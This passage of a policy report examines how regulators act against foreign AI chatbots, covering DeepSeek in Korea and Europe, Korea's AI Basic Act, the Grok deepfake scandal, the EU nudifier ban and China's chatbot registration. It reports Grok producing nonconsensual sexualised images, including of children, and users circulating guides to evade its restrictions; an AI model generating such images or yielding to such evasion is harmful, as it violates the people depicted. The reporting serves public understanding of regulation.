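DeepSeek restored the app four days later. Christakis and Raj say the company accepted the recommendations, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. The PIPC planned at least two follow-up checks. It could easily confirm that the Korean privacy policy was online and that users could opt out of training, but confirming from Seoul that Volcano had deleted every prompt would have been much harder.

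### Why DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea

Christakis and Raj attribute the different outcomes partly to the PIPC's reputation for tough enforcement and partly to DeepSeek's commercial interests. DeepSeek had reason to take the PIPC's warnings seriously. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the PIPC had required the deletion of an AI model in a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay because data had been illegally transferred to China.

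DeepSeek also wanted to stay in South Korea, and a threat to exclude a company works only if the company wants to be in the market. The PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-su, said in March that DeepSeek considered the South Korean market important, whereas DeepSeek had told the Garante that it had no plans to enter Italy's.

The PIPC's demands were also easier to meet. DeepSeek could translate a document, add a setting and stop sending prompts to one company without redesigning its service. European regulators objected to DeepSeek storing data in China, where the authorities have extensive powers to obtain it. To satisfy the regulators, DeepSeek might have had to move its servers or show that Europeans' data was as safe in China as in the EU.

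The Garante acted faster than the PIPC, prohibiting the processing two days after its first letter and well before its deadline for answers. DeepSeek had already said that European law did not apply to it, though more patience might have helped. In May 2025, Berlin's data-protection authority made a request before taking further action, and DeepSeek did not comply.

In February 2025 DeepSeek published a privacy policy with a section for European users, which gave legal grounds for each use of their data and stated that the company stored the data in China. But Christakis and Raj found that the December version still gave Europeans no clear way to opt out of having their prompts used for training. South Koreans had been able to opt out since March.

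DeepSeek needs European customers less than most large developers do. Christakis and Raj report that its worldwide downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model, although its market shares in the West are low. They cite Microsoft's estimates that DeepSeek's share is 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

The Garante had good reason to expect its order might work, because a similar one had worked against OpenAI. In March 2023, the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT over the lack of a valid legal basis for training on personal data, poor information for users and inadequate age checks. OpenAI, which had no office in the EU but had appointed a representative there, responded by blocking Italian users itself.

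OpenAI then improved its privacy notices and let people object to the use of their data for training, and the Garante lifted the ban within weeks. In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for its earlier conduct. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj.

In both cases, the Garante was trying to stop a foreign company from processing data on computers outside Italy. It could not switch off either chatbot. OpenAI obeyed because it wanted to do business in Europe, and probably also because it expected the Garante to lift the ban if it cooperated.

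### Berlin's request to the app stores

When a developer refuses to cooperate, a regulator can turn to the app stores instead. Most people install phone apps through Apple or Google, and both companies run their European stores through subsidiaries in the EU. A store can remove an app in one country and keep it available elsewhere.

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek to stop sending German users' data to China, meet the legal conditions for doing so, or withdraw its app from the German app stores. It had stronger evidence than Italy's Garante that DeepSeek was targeting local users, because the app and its store descriptions were available in German.

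DeepSeek did not comply. The Edge Singapore reports that the Berlin authority decided against a fine because it could not have enforced one in China. Instead, the authority notified Apple and Google on 27 June that the app was illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

Under Article 16 of that law, anyone can report illegal content to a platform. The platform must consider the report and decide what to do, but it does not have to remove the content. If a report makes the illegality clear without detailed legal analysis, the platform can be held liable, so platforms usually have an incentive to remove obviously illegal material.

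The Berlin data protection authority argued that DeepSeek's app was breaking the GDPR's rules on transferring personal data outside the EU. Christakis disagrees, citing guidance from the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national authorities cooperate. Under that guidance, a foreign company that collects data directly from users in the EU is not making a "transfer" as those rules define it. The company still has to protect the data and have a legal basis for using it, so DeepSeek may have broken the GDPR even if the Berlin authority relied on the wrong provision.

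Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects more broadly that if data-protection authorities make such requests regularly, Apple and Google will have to settle complicated legal disputes that normally belong to regulators and courts. The two companies might also remove an app in one EU country and keep it in another, although the same data protection law applies in both.

Apple and Google refused to block DeepSeek. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection said in its annual report, *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*, that it would complain to the companies about their decisions and might then take the dispute to an outside settlement body. It had no binding order to enforce against the stores.

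Even if the stores had agreed, Germans could have kept using DeepSeek's website. Removing an app from stores also leaves it on phones that already have it, as the suspension in South Korea showed. The app stores can slow a chatbot's growth, which may be enough to get a developer to negotiate if it wants more users in that country.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires some foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative. The Act covers conduct abroad that affects South Korea's market or users. It also requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as healthcare and hiring.

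A foreign AI company with no address or place of business in South Korea must appoint a representative if it meets any of these thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total revenue in the previous year | 1 trillion won (about $700 million) |
| Revenue from AI services in the previous year | 10 billion won (about $7 million) |
| Average daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year | 1 million |

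The company must appoint the representative in writing and report the appointment to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The representative must have an address or place of business in South Korea. It submits the results of the company's safety work to the ministry, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as high-impact, and supports the measures that the Act requires for such systems. If the representative breaks the law while doing these jobs, the Act treats the foreign company as having done so.

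#### The compute threshold

The Act's safety duties for the largest models start at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. South Korea's implementing rules add other conditions, including that the system uses the most advanced technology. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and maintain a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

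Few models meet the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used less than half that much compute, and DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth. A foreign company may need to name a representative even if none of its models comes close to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the representative requirement has its own threshold.

The Act might not require DeepSeek to appoint a representative. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, so its AI revenue may be small for its number of users. The user threshold is based on daily use, and the 1.5 million people whose data DeepSeek may have mishandled in early 2025 were not necessarily using the app every day. If DeepSeek is below all three thresholds, the ministry may have to find another way to contact it, much as the PIPC did in 2025.

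#### Fines and compliance

A company can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000, for failing to appoint a required representative or for disobeying an order to correct a violation. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines, so companies have not been at risk of them during 2026.

The fine would not deter a large developer even without the grace period. For a company that just meets the total revenue threshold, the fine is 0.003% of annual revenue, compared with the EU AI Act's maximum of 3%. Large companies are more likely to comply with the South Korean rule because appointing a representative is cheap and they want good relations with the government.

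It is unclear which companies have complied. OpenAI and Google easily exceed the total revenue threshold, but both have subsidiaries in South Korea. If a subsidiary counts as the parent company's place of business, the parent does not need a separate representative. ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had recently appointed someone in South Korea by February 2025. This was during the PIPC's investigation under data protection law, so it does not show that DeepSeek has complied with the AI Basic Act.

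The first appointment apparently was not enough even under data protection law. In April 2025 the PIPC was still recommending that DeepSeek designate a proper representative, and Nam said the PIPC would use the representative to monitor the company's compliance more closely.

### What a local representative can and cannot do

The most obvious use of a representative is to receive letters. The AGCM tried to notify DeepSeek of its investigation on 2 April 2025 and got no reply. According to DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the proposal its Italian lawyers filed that September, the AGCM therefore published the notice in its official bulletin on 16 June. DeepSeek first asked to see the case file on 27 August, nearly five months after the AGCM first tried to contact it. The case moved quickly once DeepSeek had lawyers in Milan, and the company offered its first commitments in mid-September.

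Users also need a local representative they can contact. In February 2025, Luxembourg's data-protection authority warned that people would find it "difficult, if not impossible" to exercise their rights against DeepSeek because the company had no representative in the EU. A user in Luxembourg who wanted her data deleted would have had to pursue the company in China.

Greece's data-protection authority helped to get DeepSeek to name a representative. It issued an interim ruling on 21 May 2025, and a week later DeepSeek told the authority that it had appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna. The authority closed its investigation of the missing representative the next day. DeepSeek's privacy policy now names Prighter as the contact for European users' requests.

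But a representative appointed under one law may not be able to act under another. Prighter represents DeepSeek under the GDPR, but the AGCM still had to publish its consumer-law notice in June. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, explains that each EU law sets different tasks and requirements for representatives. A foreign developer may need one for data protection and another for the AI Act. It can appoint the same firm to do both, but a regulator that writes to the wrong representative may still have to start again.

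A developer can appoint a representative and still not cooperate. The Garante listed the lack of a representative among DeepSeek's violations, but its order was still in force eight months after DeepSeek appointed Prighter. The appointment corrected that violation but did not resolve the dispute over storing data in China. The Berlin authority also failed to win its case that summer, although DeepSeek had an address in the EU by then.

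A regulator usually cannot collect a foreign developer's fines from its local representative. A law could make representatives liable for their clients' fines, but few firms would then agree to represent a developer that regulators were likely to punish, and those that did would charge a lot. Requiring the developer to deposit money in the country would address the problem more directly, though it might discourage small developers from offering their services there.

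When the PIPC wanted DeepSeek to stop sending prompts to Volcano, engineers in China had to make the change. A law firm representing DeepSeek in Seoul or Vienna could have passed on and explained the request, but could not have changed the app or checked what the company's servers were doing. A subsidiary with engineers may be able to do more, depending on how much access the parent company gives them.

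The duty also doesn't help authorities regulate copies that other people run. If a company in Busan built a chatbot on DeepSeek's published weights, the South Korean authorities would have to deal with that company, but they wouldn't need a representative because the company is in South Korea.

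## Grok's sexualised images: how countries acted against a foreign chatbot

Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, an American chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs. Several governments acted within weeks, mainly under laws about online platforms rather than laws about AI. X restricted the image tool in mid-January, before any regulator had ruled against it, but this only partly worked. In early December, British and EU regulators had still not reached a decision in their investigations.

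Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, a general-purpose model. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* explains that xAI created it as a standalone chatbot and that X, another Musk company, embedded a version in its platform. Platform laws cover the version on X much better than the standalone chatbot.

### What happened on X

X launched a feature for altering images and videos in late December 2025. Users soon realised they could ask Grok to undress people in images without their consent, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They needed only a picture and a few words, and the Grok account could share the result on X. Some of the images showed women in violent or humiliating scenes.

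Harrison Dupré puts the total in the millions. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the week from 25 December to 1 January, Computer Weekly reports. In 53% of the images, people wore "minimal attire", and 81% of those images showed people presenting as women. The study gives proportions, not a total. Minimal attire can include swimwear, so the study does not show how many of the images were illegal.

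*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this figure from a sample of Grok's images, so the true number could be higher or lower.

X at first treated the problem as misconduct by its users. In early January it said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. The threat may have deterred some people, but it did not change the tool. By 15 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), welcomed the change but continued its investigation.

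X said that Grok would stop undressing real people in images, but only in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Somebody in a country without such a law could therefore still use Grok to undress a woman in Britain.

The restrictions also failed in some cases. Grok still made sexualised images when users said outright that the person had not consented, according to Reuters reporting cited in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some of the deepfakes may have predated January,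 but xAI had not removed them.

### Temporary blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia and Malaysia reportedly blocked Grok temporarily in January. Blocking is usually the fastest measure because it needs nothing from the developer. When Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January, Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* said that Britain "could be next to block Grok".

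It is hard to tell how much the blocks achieved. X announced its restrictions the same month, but it was also under pressure from Britain and the press. A block also stops people from using the chatbot for other tasks, such as translation or programming. Blocking only Grok's website would leave the version on X available, along with the images already there.

Other authorities chose investigations or lawsuits:

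| Authority | Legal means | Company | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act | X | 12 January 2026 |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | X | 26 January 2026 |
| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Data protection law | X and xAI | 3 February 2026 |
| Oregon and Virginia (US) | Lawsuits alleging that the company misled consumers | SpaceX, which now owns xAI | November 2026 |

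In France, prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report from March that Vergnolle cites.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act regulates search engines, pornography sites and services on which users share content with one another. A platform such as X must assess the risk that its users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate measures to prevent this, and quickly remove such content when it learns of it. These duties had applied since March 2025, so Ofcom did not need a new law.

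Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. Ofcom has confirmed that X met the deadline. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that provides the platform. It sent X legally binding requests for information the following week.

In February and March, Ofcom planned to test Grok on X with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). This kind of test is useful with a foreign model because it shows how the model responds to users without requiring access to the weights, though it cannot show why the model responds that way.

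The investigation then slowed down. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reports that pornography had sometimes been visible to accounts that X had not verified as belonging to adults. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case without making a finding. At the time of the update, Ofcom was still examining whether X did enough about illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It had not issued a provisional decision, but hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

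X made its main change within ten days of Ofcom's first letter, while the legal case has lasted most of a year. The letter probably helped, but X was facing so much criticism that it might have acted anyway.

#### Fines and blocking orders

Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to stop dealing with a platform, or internet providers to block it.

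Ofcom has a poor record of collecting fines. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), an October letter to a House of Lords committee, reported that Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their fines totalled £135,000. Most of the companies Ofcom had pursued were small and based overseas, and some had deliberately registered in places that require little information about owners. Griffiths, who directs Ofcom's online safety work, expects large companies to be more likely to pay and to have British assets that Ofcom can seize if they don't.

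A blocking order is also difficult to get. Ofcom must show that the platform is still breaking the law, so it can't seek an order against a company that has since complied or shut out British visitors. If X's January restrictions had worked perfectly, they would probably have removed the grounds for a block. Even an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom seek orders before a site reappears, or giving it the power to order a company directly to take urgent action during an investigation.

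### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Commission opened its investigation two weeks after Ofcom. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) require very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their services (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). The Commission is examining whether X did so before adding Grok's functions to its platform in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At the same time, it extended an older investigation into how X recommends posts to users.

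X announced its restrictions before the formal investigation opened, so the investigation did not cause them. It could still establish what X should have done before releasing the tool.

Vergnolle studied the three annual risk reports that X has published under the DSA and found that none assessed Grok. In one, X acknowledged that people work hard to evade controls on child sexual abuse material, but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". X's discussion of protecting children mostly covered keeping minors off the platform or checking their age, which does little for a child whose photo somebody else uploads.

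Vergnolle argues that X had to assess each version of Grok because each is either part of X's service or a related system. X might reply that Grok is a separate service from a separate company. Her argument is strongest for the Grok account on X, which answers users' posts and shares images there. If the Commission rejected her argument, a platform could avoid assessing a risky feature by having an affiliated company provide it.

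On 3 December, Vergnolle was still treating the outcome as open. More than ten months had passed since the investigation began.

### Free speech and lawful use

Musk said that Grok's critics were looking for an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that he also accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech. The US government objects more generally to the EU's Digital Services Act, and Vergnolle says it has put intense pressure on European regulators to scale back enforcement.

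Free speech is a weak defence of these images. Sexual material involving children is illegal under US federal law too, and Shultz, Heumann and colleagues note in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026) that new American rules require platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours. Oregon and Virginia allege that xAI deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. No court has ruled on this yet, but the lawsuits show that objections to Grok come from the US as well as Europe.

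The concern about speech is more serious for blocking. A court order blocking X in Britain would cut people off from everything else on the platform to stop one misuse of one tool. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because they could affect freedom of expression. Improving the image tool's safeguards would interfere much less with lawful speech, but only Musk's companies can do that.

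### What platform laws leave out

In January, regulators could already use platform laws, but AI laws were not ready. The UK had no law on frontier models. The EU's AI Act did not yet ban systems that make such images, and the Commission could not enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models until August. Evidence about content was also easier to gather, since a regulator can look at an image on X without knowing how xAI trained Grok.

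Musk's control of both X and xAI also helped, because pressure on X led to changes in Grok. If an unrelated foreign developer had made the model, X could only have removed the tool or filtered its output.

Ofcom had little power over the separate Grok chatbot. It said the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that cannot generate pornography, does not search the web and lets users interact only with the chatbot itself. A chatbot that generates pornography must check users' ages, and Ofcom considered investigating xAI over this, but it could not investigate the chatbot's creation of illegal images. If a man uses the chatbot to undress a colleague in a photo, the Act's duties on illegal content apply when he posts the picture on X, but generally not when he keeps it on his phone.

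British criminal law partly fills this gap. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already a crime, and creating or requesting one without consent has been a crime since 6 February. These offences apply to the user and do not require the developer to make its model safer.

The DSA has a different weakness. Its strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, but Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 50, including 46 women, were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were accessible online. The sites also had pages for 22 members that put links to image generators next to the member's biography or portrait.

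### The EU's ban on AI systems that make such images

In July 2026, the European Union added two prohibitions to the AI Act, and both have applied since 2 December. One covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. With a few exceptions, companies may not put such systems on the EU market, and nobody may use an AI system in the EU to make either kind of material.

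The ban clearly covers a "nudifier", an app intended to undress people in images. Grok has many other uses, so a second test applies. xAI would break the ban if people could predictably and repeatedly get such images from Grok without significant technical modification, and if it lacked reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The safeguards could include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive accounts. They do not have to be perfect, but they must reflect the state of the art and demonstrably make such images less likely. The provider also has to correct misuse that it observes or others report. xAI will find it harder to argue that it has complied if it does nothing about publicly circulating guides to evading Grok's restrictions.

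The ban applies to standalone chatbots as well as those built into platforms, so it closes the gap that Ofcom described. But it would not cover all the images from January. The EU excluded partly nude images that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity, so a photo altered to show a woman in a bikini will usually fall outside the ban, even if it humiliates her. She may still have a claim under national privacy law.

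The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, whose powers over general-purpose models already apply to xAI. The AI Office is generally responsible when one corporate group makes both the model and the product, or when the product is part of a very large platform, and Grok meets both conditions.

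For a chatbot inside such a platform, the platform's risk assessment under the DSA is meant to be the starting point. This won't work well if the platform leaves the chatbot out of the assessment, as X did, but the AI Office can still investigate the chatbot itself.

#### The first day of the ban

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on 2 December. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October.

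Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person, to avoid using anybody's photo without consent. No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This does not prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the test did not exist. The sites' main precaution appeared to be asking users to confirm that they had consent. The EU expects a system intended for such images to have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating consent, and a ticked box is unlikely to be enough.

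The operators of these sites may be hard to find, but some of the companies they depend on are easy to find. Mantzarlis found that the sites used services from Cloudflare and Google. On the same day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudifiers. Shultz and colleagues want payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to have legal duties too.

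#### Open-weight models and private use

At least two of the sites sent photos to a model that they labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The operator of a nudifier is clearly responsible for what it builds, but the original developer's responsibility is less certain, partly because the ban applies to AI systems and the developer may have published only a model.

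AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, warned in April that a ban could make open-source developers liable for misuse even if they had taken reasonable precautions. The final text addresses this by requiring only reasonable safeguards and taking into account how the developer released the system. Shultz and colleagues, by contrast, wanted the rules to explicitly cover misuse of open-weight models.

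A small amount of fine-tuning can strip an open-weight model of its safeguards. If that counts as a "significant technical modification", the developer may not be responsible for the result. Otherwise, the developer may have to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which is much harder. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines about the ban until 8 January 2027.

The AI Act also exempts individuals from the duties of deployers when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. A man who downloads a model and uses it on his own computer to make a nude image from a neighbour's photo may therefore not be covered by the ban on use. National criminal law may still apply to him, but no platform or developer would see the image, so the police would probably learn of it only if he shared it or somebody found it.

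## China's registration rule for chatbots offered to its public

Since August 2023, companies have had to register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the public in mainland China. Italy, South Korea and Britain, by contrast, acted against foreign chatbots that already had users in their countries.

The CAC had registered 1,245 services by 31 October 2026. GPT, Claude and Gemini do not appear to be among them. The best-known foreign entry is Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's devices. Apple adapted it heavily for China and plans to release it there in December 2026, more than two years after its American launch.

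### Which services need registration

The rule comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC issued with six other government bodies. The measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is based. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, notes that "provider" includes a company that supplies its service through an API.

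The Measures have no compute threshold and no test of generality, so they cover even a small image generator if the public can use it. Companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations are exempt when they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, however capable the model is.

A carmaker in Shenzhen could therefore let its engineers write software with a foreign open-weight model without registering anything. If it put the same model in its cars as an assistant for drivers, the Measures would apply. Most of China's AI rules bind providers and place few duties on users, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' analyses.

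A service offered to the public must be registered if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The test is vague, but a general chatbot will almost certainly meet it, because users can ask it about politics.

### The security assessment

Before registering, the provider must carry out a security assessment. The provider applies through the CAC's local office, which forwards the application to the national office, according to the city of Guangzhou's *Guide to Algorithm Filing and Large-Model Filing and Registration*. If the application succeeds, the CAC publishes the service's name and registration number.

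TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, describes what the assessment should include. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and invasion of privacy. At least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable.

The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making the chatbot refuse every question on these subjects.

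The 31 risks are mostly about what a chatbot might tell its users. The document asks developers to pay attention to hacking and biological weapons, but sets no passing score for either. By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for such capabilities but cannot stop a release.

A more detailed national standard has applied since November 2025. *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the standard adds procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. The translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given the intense competition between Chinese developers.

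Chinese officials call the process a filing, but it works more like a licence because the provider cannot lawfully launch the service until the CAC accepts the filing.

### Why foreign models cannot run behind Chinese products

Many Chinese companies build apps on a model that someone else developed. The CAC describes a simpler procedure for them in its *Announcement on Registered Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)* (2026). If an app directly uses a registered model, for example through an API, the company can register the app with the CAC's local office. The company must then tell users which registered model the app uses and give the registration number.

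Under TC260-003, a provider that builds its service on another company's foundation model must use a registered one. The document is not a law, but the authorities use it to judge applications. The Interim Measures themselves require providers to use foundation models from lawful sources.

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou builds a homework app for Chinese customers on Anthropic's Claude. Because Claude is unregistered, the app does not qualify for local registration. The start-up could apply for national registration instead, but it would have to answer for training data it has never seen. If it switched to Alibaba's Qwen, which is registered, it could use the local procedure.

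Downloading a foreign open-weight model would not obviously help. The start-up could run Meta's Llama on its own computers in Hangzhou without sending any data abroad, but it would still be building a public service on an unregistered model. It might retrain Llama heavily and try to register the result as its own. TC260-003 does not specify how much retraining would be enough, whereas the EU has an indicative one-third test.

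Article 20 of the Measures covers foreign developers that serve Chinese users directly from abroad. If a service from outside mainland China breaks the rules, the CAC must notify the relevant organisations so that they can take "technical measures and other necessary measures". This allows the CAC to have internet providers block the service without the developer's cooperation. Italy's order against DeepSeek, by contrast, bound only the company.

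OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so abolishing the registration rule would not by itself make ChatGPT or Claude available there.

### What is on the register

The register has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the totals for 2024, and the CAC's announcement gives the latest ones:

| Date | Services registered nationally | Apps registered locally |
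|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These figures count services, and one company can have several. Alibaba's language model and its image and video model, for example, have separate numbers.

Whether the register includes a foreign model depends on what counts as foreign. On 15 July 2026, the CAC announced the registration of seven AI services for phones. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) lists services from Apple, Samsung and five Chinese manufacturers (Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia).

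Several flagship phones from the South Korean company Samsung will come with MiniCPM, a small model from the Chinese company ModelBest, according to the July issue of *Artificial Intelligence Monthly* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

Apple's case is less clear. According to *Apple Intelligence Adds Tablet and Laptop Filings* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, Reuters reported in August that Apple had trained a language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support. If so, the register does include an American company's model, but one made specially for China.

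### Apple's two-year wait

Apple released the first Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024. They summarise notifications, rewrite text and edit photos, and users can send harder requests to ChatGPT. Apple could not offer the same package in China.

That November, a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies would face a "difficult and long process" if they brought their own AI, but a "simple and straightforward" one if they used an approved Chinese model, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024).

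Apple chose to work with Alibaba, and the two companies submitted several products to the CAC in early 2025. By June the applications had stalled amid trade tensions between the United States and China, according to a Financial Times report cited in iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025). If the trade dispute caused the delay, better test results would have done little to help Apple.

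In March 2026, Apple Intelligence briefly appeared on iPhones across mainland China without approval. You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer, said this exposed Apple to administrative penalties, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*. But the CAC registered the service four months later.

The registration is in the name of Apple's Shanghai subsidiary, so the CAC has a company within its reach to hold responsible. Apple also needed permission from the industry ministry, which in October allowed it to add two Alibaba models to iPhones, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). The same article says that Apple must also get government approval for later updates to the models.

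Apple opened the features to developers for testing on 4 November and plans to release them to the public in December with iOS 27.3. It extended its CAC registration to iPads and laptops on 9 November, but the December release is only for iPhones.

#### What Apple changed

The Chinese version will have about 18 new features, according to China Daily's *Apple AI to intensify competition* (2026). It will not include Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that Apple introduced in June, or the image generator Image Playground.

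In China, Qwen takes ChatGPT's place in Apple Intelligence. Users can send it some requests through Siri, ask it about photos and documents, or have it write new text. Apple's own models still handle the other features, according to ifeng's guide *Apple Intelligence Arrives in China* (2026). Apple had not explained exactly how it divides the work or where it processes the data.

MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reports that cloud requests go to servers in China instead of Apple's own private cloud system. iPhones sold in mainland China also download a content filter, and they keep both the filter and the Chinese version of the features when their owners travel abroad.

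These changes go much further than those South Korea obtained from DeepSeek. China got Apple to replace its outside model supplier, filter content on the phone and accept that updates need official approval. Apple had strong reasons to agree, because China is its second-largest market and Chinese rivals such as Huawei were already selling phones with AI features.

### What China gains

The CAC knows which public chatbots are lawful, which company is responsible for each and, for locally registered apps, which model they use. Nobody in Britain or Italy has a comparable list.

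The CAC can also demand changes before launch, when it has the most leverage, because a foreign company cannot enter the Chinese market until it complies. Other governments have had to threaten foreign companies with losing a market they already had.

But the register does not cover every chatbot in use. According to Merits & Tree, the CAC reported in July that the first stage of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is over six times the number of registered services and apps combined. Some of these products may have been registered and broken other rules, but given how many there were, it seems that many companies do not wait for permission.

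Registration also does little about the dangers that worry AI safety researchers most. A developer can train a powerful model and use it internally without registering it, and blocking a website cannot stop attacks by AI agents that people run from abroad.

### What it costs

Censorship is the most serious drawback. The Measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and the assessment checks for political content as well as fraud and discrimination. A chatbot that freely described the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 would be unlikely to pass. A government that wanted only the list and the accountable company could leave out the political tests, but any system of prior approval gives officials an opportunity to add them.

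People in China also have fewer models to choose from and may have to wait longer for new features. The loss is smaller than it would be in most countries because China has strong developers, whose open-weight models people in the United States also use. If a country without such developers copied the rule, its people might have access only to much weaker chatbots.

Some people get around the restrictions with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer in another country. The Measures target providers, so they do not penalise people who reach a foreign chatbot this way, although other Chinese rules restrict unauthorised VPNs. These users lack the protections of the Chinese system and often get no support from the developer, which may close their accounts if it discovers where they are.

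Prior approval also gives officials wide discretion. If the trade dispute held up Apple's application, the CAC used a safety procedure for another purpose or let someone else do so. A company in Apple's position has little reason to complain publicly, because it will need approval again for its next update.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

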